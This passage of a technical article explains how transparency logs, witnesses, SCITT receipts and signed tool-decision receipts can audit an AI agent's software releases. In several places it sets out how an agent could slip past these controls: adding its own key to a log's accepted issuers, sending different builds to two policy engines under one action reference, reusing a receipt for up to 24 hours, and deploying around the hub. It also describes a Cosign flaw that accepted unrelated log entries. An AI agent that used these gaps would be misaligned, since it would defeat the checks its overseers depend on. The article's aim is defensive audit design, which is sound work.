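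If readers recognise *n* witnesses and require signatures from *t* of them, two conflicting roots need 2*t* signatures in total, so at least 2*t* − *n* witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses and a threshold of two, the operator could show one history to one honest pair and a different history to another. A threshold of three would require at least one witness to break the rules by signing both roots, and a threshold of four would require at least three. However, with a threshold of four, two unavailable witnesses would be enough to stop the log from publishing an accepted root.

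This calculation assumes that everyone recognises the same witnesses. A contributor to the mailing list for Sigsum, a minimal public log for signatures, points out that if a user and a monitor trust no witnesses in common, the log can show each set of witnesses a different tree without anyone noticing. The payment company and the bank would therefore have to agree on a list of witnesses that the agent cannot edit.

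Witnesses don't evaluate the records, so they would sign a root that covers a malicious release as readily as any other. Some public witnesses are also still trial services. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency*, for example, lists a testing witness and a staging one, which the network operator runs as a courtesy to developers.

### Certificate Transparency and Rekor

Certificate Transparency is the best-known deployment of these trees. It addresses the risk that an authority will issue a website certificate to someone who does not control the site. Authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp, which browsers can require before they accept the certificate. Site owners watch the logs for certificates they did not request and can ask the authority to revoke them.

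The timestamp is only a promise to include the certificate. Anyone who has seen one can later request an inclusion proof, and if the log can't supply it, that shows the log has failed to do what was promised. A release gate has more time than a browser loading a page, so the payment company can wait for the inclusion proof instead of relying on the timestamp.

Version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency, from 2021, is experimental. It formally replaced version 1, but working logs have mostly kept version 1's format. Separately, a participant from Google's certificate authority notes in the Certificate Transparency Policy group's *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (2026) that browsers no longer require a Google log and now support logs served as static files.

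Rekor, a public log described in Sigstore's *Rekor*, applies the same idea to software signatures. Anyone can query it for an inclusion proof, and a monitor checks whether the log has stayed append-only. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced version 2, which starts a new log each year and returns an inclusion proof with every upload. Uploads take a few seconds because the log processes them in batches. Version 2 no longer stores attestations, so the payment company would have to keep its own copies.

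Sigstore originally planned to move everyone to version 2, but now says that its public service will keep version 1 as the default "for the foreseeable future", partly because new cryptography will soon force other changes on users. The announcement of version 2 described built-in witnessing, a defence against split histories, as a feature still to come, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* now lists it among version 2's properties. Users of the default log depend instead on outsiders who audit it with separate tools.

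A log proof must also refer to the artifact being verified. Vulners' *BIT-COSIGN-2026-22703 Cosign verification accepts any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions* records a flaw in Cosign, Sigstore's signing and verification tool. An attacker could construct a bundle that passed verification even though its Rekor entry did not reference the artifact's digest, signature or public key. Before versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 fixed the flaw, Cosign could have accepted a genuine log entry for one release as proof that a different, unlogged release had been logged.

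### SCITT: the general form

Certificate Transparency covers certificates, but an agent's release produces test results, approvals, scans and deployment records. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud et al., 2026) describes a log that can hold any of these. The IETF published the architecture, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), in June 2026 as a standards-track document, along with a companion standard for the receipt format.

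The hub's decision to deploy a payment build would go through a SCITT log as follows:

1. The hub signs a statement that identifies the hub as issuer and the build as subject.
2. The log's operator, called a transparency service, checks the hub's signature against its list of trust anchors.
3. The service applies its registration policy, which sets any further conditions for entry.
4. It adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.
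5. The hub attaches the receipt to the statement. The bank can check both offline if it already has the public keys of the hub and the service.

The service must also register its own policy and trust anchors in the log. If an agent with access to the service added its own key to the accepted issuers, auditors would see the change, but the service would keep accepting the agent's statements until somebody responded.

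Birkholz and colleagues point out that registering a statement, like signing it, doesn't make it true. Entries may also be logged in a different order from the one in which issuers signed them, so the bank can't infer from position in the log alone that the tests came before the deployment.

Issuers can also leave statements out of the log. The company could log 49 deployments and omit the fiftieth, and the tree would show no sign of the omission. To prevent this, those who rely on the statements should refuse any that lack a receipt. In the payment company's case, the servers should refuse any build without one. The bank can also check for omissions if it receives an attested list of the builds running on the servers. Any digest on that list without a log entry points to a deployment that bypassed the hub.

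### Signed receipts for agents' decisions

Farley's specification, known as Acta, defines a small record for each decision about an agent's use of a tool. The signer is usually a program between the agent and its tools, which evaluates the policy and holds the private key. A receipt for a deployment could contain the following:

| Field | Required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | yes | deploy |
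| Decision | yes | allow |
| Time of issue | yes | 22 March 2026, 14:32:06 UTC |
| Issuer | yes | identifier of the signing key |
| Agent's trust tier | no | privileged |
| Policy digest | no | SHA-256 of the policy in force |
| Payload digest | no | SHA-256 of the tool's input or output |
| Action reference | no | a digest shared with other engines |

Receipts can also form a hash chain, in which each receipt contains the digest of the whole previous one, including its signature. Verifiers must not take the issuer's public key from the receipt itself. Farley added this rule after a public test showed that an earlier version let verifiers do this.

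The required fields alone would make a poor release record. They record that the policy allowed "deploy" but not which build, because Farley forbids raw arguments to protect privacy. The payload digest can fill this gap if it covers an input that names the build. The company should leave the digest's optional preview of up to 256 characters empty, because it would reveal some of the arguments that Farley wants to keep out.

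The action reference lets two policy engines show that they considered the same action. Suppose the hub checks the release evidence while a separate service checks the agent's delegation. Each computes

action reference = SHA-256(agent, action type, required scope, timestamp),

after putting the fields into a standard order and format. If both use the same four values, they get the same digest, and an auditor can match their receipts without either engine having to trust the other. Farley reports a test in which eight receipts from two engines matched a single reference.

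Both engines have to take the timestamp from the original request, because their own clocks would produce different digests. A matching reference also doesn't prove that they received the same build, because the formula leaves out the action's parameters. An agent that sent build A to the hub and build B to the delegation service, with the same timestamp, would get two receipts with the same reference. The auditor should also compare the payload digests.

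Receipts don't have to include a nonce, and Farley recommends rejecting those more than 24 hours old. That may be enough for an audit, but a gate that accepted such a receipt as permission could let an agent reuse it for up to 24 hours. To stop an issuer from backdating receipts, the company can submit them to Rekor, which provides independent evidence that a receipt existed by a certain time.

Acta is an individual Internet-Draft with no formal standing at the IETF. The April 2026 version was set to expire on 27 October. Farley, whose company ScopeBlind makes software for issuing receipts, counts 11 implementations. Eight come from ScopeBlind and its Veritas Acta project. The other three are Microsoft software that reads receipts, an Amazon policy engine that does not produce them, and Rekor.

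Dapr, an open-source system for running distributed applications and long workflows, already has a related feature. Techzine reports claims by Diagrid, Dapr's main contributor, that Dapr 1.18 can sign a workflow's execution history with the identity of the application that ran it, pass the history to other services, and give later steps attested information about earlier ones. The release agent could then check which steps the coding agent's workflow had completed. The report doesn't mention an outside log. A company that controls the signing identities might still be able to replace an entire history, so a bank would want the history's digest in a log that the company doesn't run.

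### Permission, execution and outcome

Receipts are easy to over-read, because a signed "allow" looks like proof that something happened. One of ScopeBlind's tools issues separate receipts for the decision, the execution and the outcome. For the payment build, the three would come from different places:

| Record | Suitable signer | What it shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | the hub | the policy permitted this build | the deployment never ran, or installed something else |
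| Execution | the deployment service | the service installed this build on these servers | the build discards foreign-currency refunds |
| Outcome | a system that reconciles payments | customers paid once and got their refunds | the system checked too few payments or too short a period |

The agent should not sign any of them. TRACE records would mostly serve as evidence of execution. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they can use SCITT for their log entries.

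All three records should include the build's digest and the hub's request identifier, so that an auditor can match them and spot any that are missing. If a release was authorised but has no execution record, the deployment may just have timed out. An execution record with no matching authorisation is much more serious, because something reached the servers without the hub's permission. Outcome records take longest to arrive, because a fault in refunds, for example, may not show until customers ask for them.

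### How fast detection has to be

Logs help only if somebody reads them and recognises a problem, because they do not block anything by themselves. Recognising a problem is hard when the attacker uses the usual release route. The GHAPPIER release had an accurate public log entry, so probably only the maintainer, who knew that nobody had planned a release, could have found it suspicious. Tools for monitoring logs are also incomplete. Sigstore describes its monitor's ability to watch for particular signers as a work in progress, and version 2 of Rekor has dropped the old search index.

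In the worst case, the time from a bad release to its removal is

T = s + m + r,

where *s* is the time until the log entry appears, *m* the interval between the monitor's checks, and *r* the time a person needs to investigate and respond. With a few seconds for the log, a check every 5 minutes and a 20-minute response, T is about 25 minutes. The most popular TanStack package had more than 12 million downloads a week, or about 1,190 a minute. If downloads were evenly spread and all fetched the newest version, some 30,000 would take place before the removal. Detection at that speed would still be worthwhile, since most of the week's users would be safe.

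A public log may be useless for an irreversible action. The Bybit signers' transaction gave the attackers control of the wallet as soon as it took effect, and even a perfect log would only have recorded it. A software deployment can also be less reversible than it looks, because restoring the old version of a payment system doesn't recover leaked customer details.

The log can help with such actions if the company uses it before they take effect. The hub would register its decision, wait for a fixed period and deploy only if nobody objected. The wait has to be longer than T, so 30 minutes would suit the figures above, provided the people who monitor the log are on duty and able to cancel the release. However, urgent fixes would also have to wait, and customers would face another half hour of double charges. The company could reserve the delay for actions it cannot undo, such as deleting records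 or sending large payments.

Requiring a log entry also makes every release depend on the log being available. Sigstore aims for 99.5 percent availability for its public service, which permits about 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. A company that can't accept that much downtime could register with several logs and require a receipt from any one of them, although its monitor would then have to watch them all.

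### What a public log gives away

Competitors and attackers can learn something from every public log entry. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an analyst could combine a log with related storage services to work out the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its software. An attacker who saw three hurried builds of the payment service in one evening might infer that the company had found a serious flaw and not yet fixed it everywhere. If an agent includes a customer's name or a password by mistake, the company also can't delete it from an append-only log.

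Logging only a digest hides the text, but a reader can still recover short or predictable values by guessing. If a field can only be "allow" or "deny", anyone can hash both and see which matches. Farley's optional commitment mode therefore adds a random value of at least 16 bytes, called a salt, to each field before hashing it. The hashes form a Merkle tree inside the receipt. The company can later reveal one field, with its salt and an inclusion proof, while keeping the others secret. For example, the bank could learn which policy applied without learning which agent made the request.

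The company can also keep the whole log private and have outside witnesses sign its roots. Witnesses need only the roots and the consistency proofs, so they learn how many records the log holds but not their contents. The company can't rewrite the log unnoticed, and it can show the bank individual records with inclusion proofs. But the public can't search the log for suspicious releases, so the company has to give access to someone who can do that and who doesn't answer to the team running the agents.
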